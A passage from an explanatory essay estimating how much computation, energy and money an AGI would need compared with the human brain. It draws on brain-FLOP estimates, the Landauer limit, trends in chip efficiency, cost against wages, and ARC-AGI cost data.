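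This calculation, like Olin-Ammentorp's, counts the signals that reach synapses. It assumes an average of 0.1 to 1 signal a second at each synapse, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second in the whole brain. The simplest model uses one FLOP per signal to add the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per signal in case the timing and randomness of real synapses matter, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

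A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Simple models of firing take 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or around 10¹⁵ for 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about a million per neuron, or 10¹⁷ for the whole brain. Some deep networks trained to predict the behaviour of a single neuron take 10⁷ to 10¹⁰, which would mean 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ for the whole brain. So there is some case for a high C, although another network might predict a neuron as accurately with less computation.

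Another approach starts with a part of the brain that machines can already match. Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes about 10⁹ calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this method less, because the retina may not be typical of the brain.

Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and he sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. He adds that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscience has reached no consensus. He also found that experts' starting points matter a great deal. Some start with a simple model and ask for evidence that it needs more detail, while others start with the full biology and ask for evidence that some of it can be left out.

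Most later estimates are near his range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, but only as a rough yardstick, not as the amount of computing needed to reproduce a mind. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives higher estimates of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ by one method and 6.24 × 10¹⁸ by another.

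Multiplying each estimate by Frontier's 12 trillionths of a joule per operation shows how much depends on C:

| Estimate of C | FLOP/s | Power at Frontier's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 125 watts |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 12 kilowatts |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 1.2 megawatts |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, highest | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | 78 megawatts |
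| Dettmers | 1.075 × 10²¹ | 13 gigawatts |
| Stiefel and Coggan, implied by the simulation | 4.4 × 10²³ | 5.5 terawatts |

Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about a thousand times the power of a 12-watt brain, so f = 1,000 is a reasonable value to try in Stiefel and Coggan's equation. These figures leave out any energy for storing and moving data beyond what Frontier used in its own benchmark, and that energy could be substantial. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the connections between chips, not arithmetic, are now the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammalian brains.

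### Simulating a brain and doing its work

The amount of computation needed to simulate a brain depends on the level of detail. Carlsmith cites 2008 estimates by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Both estimates are for the same brain, so at most one of them can be the amount of computation that thinking takes.

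Recent simulations show the same effect on a smaller scale. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has, on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The program ran at 24 petaFLOP/s (2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s), or about 280,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The paper compares this with an earlier simulation of the mouse cortex, which had only 9 million neurons but modelled each in more biophysical detail. That simulation ran at an estimated 7.3 petaFLOP/s, or about 800 million FLOP/s per neuron. The comparison is rough because the total arithmetic also depends on how long each program took to simulate one second of brain activity.

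None of this computing produces intellectual work. Feng and colleagues built their simulator to study brain disorders and test possible treatments. Nobody yet knows which biological details a simulation would need to think like the brain it simulates, and Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central, unresolved question.

If someone built a brain simulation that could do everything a person can, the computation it used would be an upper bound on the minimum that AGI needs. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when only one bridge exists. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

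Stiefel and Coggan call their figures lower bounds, as does Dettmers. All three may be right about a complete simulation of the brain, which would take more computation than they estimate if their models leave out biological processes. But AGI might not need a complete simulation. However much computation it takes to copy a brain, that can't show that every other design would also need a lot.

### What a real lower bound would take

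Computer scientists can prove lower bounds on the computation some tasks need. Sandberg's example is sorting a thousand numbers. Suppose a program can only compare two of them at a time. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. A thousand numbers can come in 1,000! (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1) different orders, so in the worst case any such program, including those nobody has written, needs at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530, comparisons. The bound doesn't apply to programs that sort by looking at the digits of each number, because they don't compare pairs.

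A similar proof for AGI would need an exact description of the tasks and an argument covering every possible way of doing them, and nobody has either. The Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but using it requires knowing how much information a thinking machine has to erase.

A reader of Byrnes's post suggested finding a lower bound by asking how fast a computer a person could simulate. Someone with pencil and paper might manage one multiplication a minute, or about 0.02 FLOP/s. A computer that slow could hardly be more capable than a person, since the person could do everything it does by following its program. The reader admitted that this bound is too low to be very useful. It may also be wrong, because an undiscovered algorithm might solve hard problems in a few steps, and people working through it by hand would then outperform people who didn't know it.

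The brain may still use close to the minimum computation for some tasks. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected there to be at least a few tasks for which the brain's methods are nearly as efficient as possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea, but if Christiano is right, a machine that does everything people do could not need much less computation than the brain performs. The relevant figure would then come from the model that does the brain's work with the least computation, not from the most detailed model. If that figure is within Carlsmith's range, the computation would draw between 125 watts and 1.2 megawatts at Frontier's efficiency. So even if intelligence takes a fixed amount of computation, a machine far less efficient than the brain could still supply it.

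## Physical limits on more efficient chips

Engineers have been cutting the energy per operation, the e in P = C × e, since the first electronic computers. A physical limit may stop them before machines match the brain's energy efficiency. That would rule out AGI only if e were still too high for anyone to power the machine.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. Resetting a memory cell to 0, whatever it held before, destroys one bit, and this releases at least

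E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Sandberg's reply to Krauss gives the minimum energy per bit as 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, less than half the correct value.

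This ceiling is a useful check on the highest estimates of the brain's computing. A 20-watt brain could not perform the 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP/s implied by Stiefel and Coggan's simulation if each operation erased even one bit. At Dettmers's 10²¹ FLOP/s, it could erase fewer than seven bits per operation, too few for ordinary digital arithmetic. Both figures describe the computing needed to imitate a brain on a computer, and the brain itself can't be doing that much digital arithmetic.

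### Why chips use far more energy than the minimum

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip released in 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation. That is some 240 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. Part of the difference arises because a single operation takes many switching events. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that even a very lean circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which some 30 switch each time. (CMOS is the standard technology for silicon chips.)

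Reliability also takes energy. Random thermal motion can flip a bit, with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At the Landauer limit, this probability is one half. If a chip makes 10¹⁹ switches a second and is allowed one error every 12 days, its error rate can be at most about one in 10²⁵ switches. That requires an energy of kT ln(10²⁵), or about 83 times the Landauer limit.

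Switching quickly raises the energy further. The Landauer limit applies to changes made infinitely slowly, while a processor switches about a billion times a second. Faster switching needs a higher voltage, and the energy to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage.

But moving data usually uses the most energy. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 trillionths of a joule in the arithmetic circuit. Sending one bit across the chip takes 0.6 trillionths, and fetching one bit from separate memory chips takes about 5 trillionths. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 trillionths of a joule, more than 500 times as much as one operation on it. Batching reduces this energy use, but smaller transistors don't help much, because the charge needed per centimetre of wire has barely changed since 2007.

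### How much better ordinary chips can get

Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy a conventional chip could use per operation by adding the cost of switching transistors to the cost of charging wires:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here Q is the energy per switch, N is the number of switches per operation, C is the wire's capacitance per metre (the charge each metre stores per volt), L is the length of wire per switch and V is the voltage. They chose a plausible range for each quantity, from today's values down to optimistic minimums, and ran the calculation on many random combinations of values.

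The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so this equals about 290 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. The range within one standard deviation is wide, from about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. The estimate leaves out chips that compute inside their memory, use analogue signals or run reversibly, which means recovering the energy of each step instead of releasing it as heat. Reversible chips could in principle go below the Landauer limit, but they would need a substantial redesign.

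Nvidia has already made some of these gains. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a paper on the cost of storing and generating data, reports that the company's B200 chip of 2024 uses 0.44 joules per trillion 16-bit operations, or about 2.3 trillion operations per joule. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit is about 130 times higher.

Whether chips can match the brain before they reach that limit depends on how much the brain computes. Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain, 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule, is well below the limit of 290 trillion. But *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 40,000 trillion per joule. If that is right, conventional chips will reach their limit at less than a hundredth of the brain's efficiency with 16-bit arithmetic, and at about a ninth with 4-bit arithmetic.

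A stall like that would not make AGI impossible. A chip at the efficiency limit for 16-bit arithmetic would draw only 3.4 kilowatts to perform 10¹⁸ operations a second. Ho and colleagues counted only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, so a complete machine would need more power. Even if it needed ten times as much, or 34 kilowatts, it would use less than 1/30,000 of the power of the largest data centre.

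### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

In a 2022 essay on LessWrong, Jake Cannell argued that the brain is already close to the physical limits for its kind of computing. He estimated the least energy the brain could need for its two main jobs, carrying signals and processing them at synapses, and compared the total with what it actually uses.

For the wiring, he took a total length of about a billion metres, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, carrying an average of 10 bits a second. He calculated that reliable signalling takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules to move one bit one nanometre, which gives

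10¹⁸ × 10 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt

Less reliable signalling might reduce this to 0.1 watts.

Cannell treated each synapse as an analogue multiplier, in which the number of charged particles crossing the membrane represents the result. Because the particles cross at random, a precision of β bits requires about 2²ᵝ particles. For 8 bits that is roughly 65,000, which he rounded to 100,000. At about 10⁻²⁰ joules per particle, each operation uses 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second use 0.1 to 1 watt.

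Together the two jobs need at least 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell put the brain's power use at about 10 watts, so on his figures the brain uses 5 to 50 times the minimum.

He mainly wanted to know how far machines could surpass the brain. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after they matched it. If it is near the limit, no machine can ever do the same kind of computing with far less energy than the brain uses.

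These limits don't make parity with the brain a condition for AGI, and Cannell expected AGI soon, on hardware much less efficient than the brain. He calculated that the connection strengths of a brain-sized network would occupy about 10¹⁵ bits. Moving them all three centimetres from memory to processor would take 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second for a single agent would draw 300 kilowatts. But if 1,000 agents shared the same network, one transfer could serve them all. He estimated that they could run on about 1,000 chips drawing roughly a megawatt in total. That is a kilowatt per agent, about 100 times his figure for a brain. He thought that the main obstacle was not knowing the brain's algorithms. With that knowledge, he wrote, training would take about a month and cost about a million dollars. He expected neuromorphic hardware to reduce the power later.

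### Disputes over Cannell's figures

The wiring figure drew the most technical criticism. One reader called Cannell's model unphysical, arguing that electrons move through a metal as waves and don't need a fixed amount of energy for every nanometre. Cannell replied that his figure matched the energy needed to charge an ordinary wire. Ho and colleagues' data support him on present-day chips. At their typical capacitance of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre, charging a wire to one volt takes ½CV², or 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre, which equals his figure.

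But that means the 10⁻¹⁹ joule figure depends on today's wires and is not a law of nature. With Ho and colleagues' most optimistic values, a tenth of that capacitance and a tenth of a volt, the energy would be a thousand times lower. Another reader pointed out that a 10-gigabit network cable can carry data 100 metres with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, 20 to 50 times less than Cannell's figure. Long cables save energy by sending each bit as a short pulse instead of charging the whole wire, which is much harder to do in the thin, resistive wires on a chip.

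The synapse figure depends heavily on precision. At 5 bits instead of 8, each operation needs about 1,000 particles and a 64th of the energy. Cannell himself cited measurements of around 5 bits, but argued that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy. One reader objected, much as Kokotajlo had, that the brain may perform more operations than thinking requires.

Another reader later offered a prize for checking the essay, and much of the discussion was about whether the physics mattered. One respondent thought that parts of it were wrong, especially on wiring, but that nothing important depended on them, because a machine could be practical even if it used 1,000 times as much power as a brain. Cannell largely agreed, except about robots. He added that the world's entire electricity supply, which he put at less than 5 terawatts, could run only 250 million AGIs at 20 kilowatts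 each. Poor efficiency would therefore limit the number of AGIs, but the limit would still be high.

The discussion also showed that comparing chips to brains by memory instead of arithmetic changes the estimate a thousandfold. Cannell had written that the chips Nvidia made in 2021 were equivalent to about 5 million brains, counting only arithmetic. But he also thought that a single brain-sized network would need the memory of about 1,000 chips, so by memory the same chips would be equivalent to only about 5,000 brains.

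### Dettmers and Fu on whether chips have stopped improving

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Dettmers made a much more pessimistic argument centred on memory. He wrote that shrinking transistors improves arithmetic more than it improves data movement, so a chip with vastly more arithmetic would spend its time waiting for data from memory. In his view, chips' performance per dollar peaked in about 2018. Since then, he argued, they have improved through features that can each be added only once, such as faster memory, circuits specialised for AI, and 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit arithmetic. He expected the remaining gains, from connecting chips better within a rack, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

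Dettmers argued that this matters for AI because steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to provide much of that growth. Without them, developers have to pay for all of it. He thought scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left before it became physically infeasible.

His conclusion that AGI will never happen also depends on a stricter definition. He requires AGI to do physical as well as intellectual work, so a machine that could do all human intellectual work in a data centre would not count. He also criticises definitions that ignore the resources a system uses. He doubts that robots will meet his standard, partly because data about the physical world is expensive to collect.

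Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that developers were using only a fraction of the capacity they already had. Leading training runs achieved about 20% of their chips' maximum arithmetic speed, and inference often achieved less than 10%. He also pointed out that the models of the time had been trained on older hardware, so the effects of the newest chips had yet to appear.

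Full use of the chips would make training at most five times as fast. Inference at 5% utilisation could in theory become twenty times as fast. These are large gains, but developers can make them only once, and they would save less energy than time because a chip draws less power when parts of it are idle. Dettmers's argument also implies low utilisation, since chips can't do arithmetic until data arrives from memory. Some of the spare capacity Fu describes may therefore be hard to use.

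### The chips and models of 2026

Prices contradict Dettmers's claim about 2018. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, took over the market.

Other data support part of his case. *To Store or To Regenerate?* gives the energy per trillion 16-bit operations as 14.14 joules for Nvidia's P100 in 2016, 1.28 for the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 for the B200 in 2024. Operations per joule therefore grew by about 82% a year in the first four years and 31% a year in the next four. Supercomputers, which chiefly use 64-bit arithmetic, show a similar slowdown. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the most efficient supercomputer performed 4.5 billion operations per joule in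 2013 and 65 billion in 2023, but that the latest rankings showed no significant improvement. Chipmakers' priorities may explain some of this slowdown. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that Nvidia's 64-bit performance peaked in 2022 and then fell as the company gave more of each chip to the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

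Del Sozzo and colleagues also confirm that memory is falling behind computation. In Nvidia's fastest chip of each year from 2007 to 2025, 16-bit operations per watt grew by 55% a year, but memory speed per watt by only 19%. They think it implausible that chip makers can keep gaining speed by using ever shorter numbers.

Even so, memory has not yet stopped progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, a measure that accounts for memory and the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. This rapid growth supports Fu's view that better system design can deliver much more, but it doesn't refute Dettmers, who expected such gains to last into 2026 or 2027.

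Models have also kept improving in the year since Dettmers wrote. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training computation has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Dettmers's rule predicts steady gains from exponentially growing computation, but the limit he expected has not appeared. His longer deadline runs until December 2027.

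Chip efficiency has recently improved by about 40% a year, a rate that would multiply it by 5.4 over five years. Training computation grows by about that much in a single year, so if efficiency stopped improving for five years but developers still increased their energy use as planned, they would fall only about one year behind the trend. The rapid growth in total energy use, even with better chips, is a much larger problem for scaling.

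### How long the gap would take to close

The 40% figure comes from *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) by Epoch AI, which still uses it in its overview of AI energy use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the energy efficiency of whole AI supercomputers improved by 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips.

If efficiency grows by a fraction r each year, closing a gap of G times takes

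t = ln G / ln(1 + r)

years. The table applies this to several measured rates.

| What improves | Gain per year | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's fastest chips, 16-bit operations per watt (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 55% | 5 years | 10 years | 16 years |
| Leading AI chips (Epoch AI) | 40% | 7 years | 14 years | 21 years |
| AI supercomputers (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 34% | 8 years | 16 years | 24 years |
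| Nvidia's fastest chips, memory speed per watt (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 19% | 13 years | 26 years | 39 years |

The last row matters most for work that uses energy mainly to fetch data, such as running a large model for a single user. All four rates are based on maximum speed and rated power, not on energy measured during real work.

The 1,000-fold column also assumes that the trend can continue for that long. At 40% a year, chip efficiency would improve by the remaining factor of 130 and reach Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit by about 2039. Closing a larger gap would probably require a different kind of hardware or models that need less computation. Changes in models are already improving efficiency. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tracked several model families on successive chips from April 2024 to August 2025 and found that newer combinations of model and chip moved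 towards higher accuracy for less energy.

If Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for AGI, B200 chips running at full speed could provide it using about 440 watts, 22 times the brain's power. If chips' energy efficiency improved by 40% a year, that gap would close in about nine years. Ostrovsky reports that less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips, so without further improvement an AGI would need roughly a kilowatt in total. If its chips reached only 5% of their maximum speed while drawing full power, the total would be about 20 kilowatts.

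## Electricity cost and the difference between possible and affordable

A machine that did a skilled person's work on 20 kilowatts would use a thousand times the power of a brain, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost only $2 an hour. A machine that needed 20 megawatts for the same work would still be an AGI by the plain definition, but its electricity would cost $2,000 an hour, and few employers would choose it over a person.

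In an exchange under Cannell's essay, a reader wrote that AGI is software that does all important intellectual tasks as well as the brain, whatever it costs. Cannell answered that an AGI is viable only if it can outcompete people, so it can't be 10,000 times less energy-efficient than they are. He put energy at about 0.1% of the cost of a human worker. The reader was discussing whether an AGI can exist, while Cannell was discussing whether anyone would employ it. Another participant noticed that neither expected energy to hold back the first human-level machine.

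### The break-even gap

Suppose a machine does the same work as a person in the same time, and electricity is its only cost. It is cheaper than the person as long as

gap < wage / (0.02 kW × price per kWh)

where the gap is the machine's power divided by the brain's 20 watts. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, 20 watts costs $0.002 an hour. An employer who pays $25 an hour could therefore save money with a machine that used up to 12,500 times as much power as a brain, or 250 kilowatts. The table shows the break-even gap for other wages and electricity prices.

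| Hourly wage | $0.05 per kWh | $0.10 per kWh | $0.20 per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.25 (US federal minimum) | 7,250 | 3,625 | 1,813 |
| $25 | 25,000 | 12,500 | 6,250 |
| $100 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |

A machine that works ten times as fast as a person can draw ten times as much power for the same cost per task. The coding agent that had a whole server to itself used at least 40 times as much energy per task as a brain, a ratio far below every figure in the table.

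Byrnes originally wrote that nobody would mind if an AGI server had 10,000 times the volume, mass and power consumption of a brain, because its electricity would still cost less than his local minimum wage. A reader calculated that 10,000 times a brain's 20 watts is 200 kilowatts, which costs $18 an hour even at $0.09 per kilowatt-hour, about the cheapest rate in the United States. That exceeds $15, the highest state minimum wage the reader knew of. Byrnes had assumed that a brain uses 12 watts, which gave him $12 an hour, just under the $14.25 minimum in Massachusetts. He corrected 10,000 to 1,000, which lowers the cost to about $2 an hour.

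The correction matters only for the lowest-paid work, since $18 is still less than $25. The reader also thought people would build a demonstration even if it were a million times less efficient than a brain.

### Chips cost more than power

Electricity is usually a small part of the cost of running an AI model. In 2023, an Nvidia A100 chip rented for about $1 an hour. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), about 10 cents of that paid for electricity, including cooling. An hourly wage of $25 would rent 25 of these chips, which together draw about 25 kilowatts, so the break-even gap falls from 12,500 to 1,250.

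For the newer H100, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that a very large buyer could rent each chip for $2.50 an hour, about half the lowest price then on offer. They estimated that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. For $25 an hour, the buyer could rent ten, which together draw 14 kilowatts, so the break-even gap is 700.

Data-centre space adds to the cost too. The reader who corrected Byrnes had received a quote of about $0.40 per kilowatt-hour for commercial space with cooling, backup power and security. At that rate, a 200-kilowatt machine would cost $80 an hour, excluding its chips.

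Because chips cost so much, the price of running an AGI depends heavily on how much computing it needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a quarter of its maximum. That gives the following costs at 2023 prices:

| Computing needed (FLOP/s) | H100s | Total cost per hour | Electricity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith, probably enough) | 1 | $2.50 | $0.10 |
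| 10¹⁶ | 10 | $25 | $1 |
| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith, high end) | 100 | $250 | $10 |
| 10²¹ (Dettmers) | 1 million | $2.5 million | $100,000 |

An AGI that needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would have passed the $25 test on electricity but failed it on chips. If chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, as Epoch AI estimates, $25 now buys about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or about 30% of what this AGI would need.

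Byrnes thinks an AGI could need much less than that. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC of the time could run a human-level AGI at human speed. Such a PC draws less than a kilowatt, so its electricity costs under 10 cents an hour. He wrote that if he was even remotely right, nobody could rule out AGI for needing too much electricity. But he assumed that someone already knew how to build the AGI and had spent a few years making it more efficient, and he expected this to take important new ideas. The median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expected human-level AI to need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, which would have cost $750 an hour at the H100's price.

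### A forecast with a $25 limit

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose definition of AGI required a system to do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". They interpreted this as $25 an hour, including any robot bodies the work needs and a share of the training cost. They chose a figure higher than what 90% of the world's workers earn because they wanted to argue about what is possible, not about the exact price. They also expected economic growth to make $25 an hour a more common wage by 2043.

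"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten things that would all have to happen by 2043, estimates the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiplies these probabilities to get 0.4%. The least likely, at 16%, is that running an AGI would cost less than $25 an hour.

They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. This estimate is much higher than Carlsmith's central figures because it treats each neuron as about a thousand times more complex than an artificial one and includes the computing that neurons do when they aren't firing. A machine that did this much computing would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour at 2023 prices, so its cost would have to fall by a factor of roughly 100,000. They thought improvements in chips would probably reduce the cost by a factor of only 10 to 100.

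The rest would have to come from an AGI that needed less computing than a brain, and they did not claim to know how much less. They gave a 10% probability to each of ten levels, from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less up to 10²⁵ or more. Their hardware forecast implies a very different chance of success at each level:

| Computing that AGI needs (FLOP/s) | Chance of costing under $25 an hour |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or less | 98% |
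| 10¹⁷ | 48% |
| 10¹⁸ | 8% |
| 10¹⁹ | 2% |
| 10²⁰ or more | close to 0 |

The average over the ten levels is 16%. Some combinations come out at almost exactly $25, and counting those as successes would raise the average to 25%. The choice of levels affects the result far more than this does. Anyone who agrees with Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough should give the first row much more than a 10% probability, and could accept everything Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say about chips and still expect AGI to be affordable.

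The 0.4% estimate in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" depends on low running costs, cheap robots and mass production of chips and power plants, as well as on whether AGI will exist. The paper calls AGI possible and likely. It says that AIs "just as intelligent as humans" could arrive before 2043 but take too much computing to run widely, and these would not meet its definition. If the requirements for cost and mass production are dropped and the other estimates stay the same, the total rises from 0.4% to about 9%.

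These two forecasters, among the most pessimistic about affordable AGI, did not think it had to match the brain's energy efficiency. They were at least 99% sure that any affordable AGI existing by 2043 would need far less computing than a brain and still be far less energy-efficient. The chip they imagined for 2038 does 10¹⁷ useful operations a second and draws about 2 kilowatts, including its supporting equipment. The AGIs they considered most likely to be affordable need 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so on such chips each would draw between 200 watts and 20 kilowatts, or 10 to 1,000 times as much as a brain.

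Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected electricity to become the main expense eventually. If the price of an H100 fell a hundredfold but its power use stayed the same, electricity would make up about 80% of the cost of running it. The break-even gap would then rise back towards the electricity-only figure. Further savings would have to come from more efficient chips, cheaper electricity or less computing. They thought less computing was by far the most likely source.

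### How many minds a gigawatt can run

Even if a machine is cheap enough to replace one worker, it could use too much power to replace many. One gigawatt, roughly what the largest data centre can draw, would run 5,000 AGIs at 200 kilowatts each, 50,000 at 20 kilowatts or a million at 1 kilowatt.

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that their use had been growing by 12% a year. The paper adds AI to an established model of the economy and the energy system. In its baseline projection, which assumes that computing does not become more efficient, American AI data centres use about 420 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 and 830 by 2050, when they account for roughly a tenth of the country's electricity.

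The 2030 figure is an average of 48 gigawatts. If all of it went to AGIs, it would run 48 million at 1 kilowatt each. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as 200 million full-time employees, more than the whole American workforce. At 200 kilowatts each, the same electricity would run only 240,000 AGIs, equivalent to about a million employees. Both kinds of AGI pass the $25 test on electricity alone, but only the 1-kilowatt AGIs could take over most of the country's intellectual work.

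Higher electricity prices may do little to limit AI use. In the model, changing how strongly AI use responds to price moved electricity demand by no more than 5%, while changing how strongly it responds to income raised demand by as much as 146% or cut it by 56%. The modellers assumed the range of responses, so this is only weak evidence about how real companies would behave. But it fits the cost figures. If power makes up a tenth of the total cost of a chip, doubling the price of power raises that total by only about 10%. Companies could keep wanting more AI until they ran out of grid connections or power stations.

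Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made a similar estimate for the whole world, calculating that AI would need about 250 million human-equivalent machines to do a tenth of all paid work. Running these machines on H100 chips would take between 3,000 and 300,000 gigawatt-sized power plants, and running them on chips 100 times as efficient would take between 30 and 3,000. The United States had the equivalent of about 1,200 such plants in 2022. Assuming that AGI was already cheap enough to use, they gave a 46% chance that the world would build enough chips and power plants in time.

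If each AGI drew a gigawatt, heat would become a problem even if power were free. A hundred million of these machines would draw 10¹⁷ watts, about as much as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so they could exist but could never do most of the world's work.

However, a limit on power restricts how many minds can run, not how well each one thinks or how well they work together. In the discussion of Cannell's essay, one reader concluded that AI would stall at about a billion brains' worth of computing until it could expand the world's energy supply. Another replied that SpaceX's employees use no more food energy than the same number of high-school students, but that nobody would call the two groups roughly equivalent.

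### Does ability come first and cheapness later?

One way to find out is to track the cost of reaching the same score on the same test. The researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests, which consist of puzzles a system has not seen before. In the first two versions, the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation that runs the tests reports costs along with scores.

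In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.7% of the tasks in the first version of ARC-AGI at $26 each, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With 172 times as much computing, it solved 87.5% at $4,560 each. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had solved only 5%. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task, and the energy they used cost a few cents. With the extra computing, o3 could therefore solve most of the tasks, but at about 900 times the price of human work.

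A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro reached a similar score for about $12 a task, roughly a 390th of the cost. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the gain in computational efficiency stark. The size of the fall is uncertain because ARC Prize had to estimate what the o3 preview cost. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, ARC Prize first put the more expensive setting at about $3,000 a task and then at possibly $30,000, before settling on today's figure. Those two estimates imply that the cost fell by a factor of between 250 and 2,500. Even after that fall, the machine still cost more than twice as much as a person.

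The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has a contest that limits entrants' hardware. ARC Prize lists the 2025 winner at 24.0%, for $0.20 a task. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard using four Nvidia L4 chips for 12 hours. Nvidia rates the L4 at 72 watts, so the four chips drew at most 288 watts, about as much as 14 brains. Their electricity for the whole test would cost around 35 cents. But the system runs a compressed version of an open model with 176 billion parameters, so somebody else had already paid for most of the training. It was also designed for these contests, and an AI that does general work could cost much more to run.

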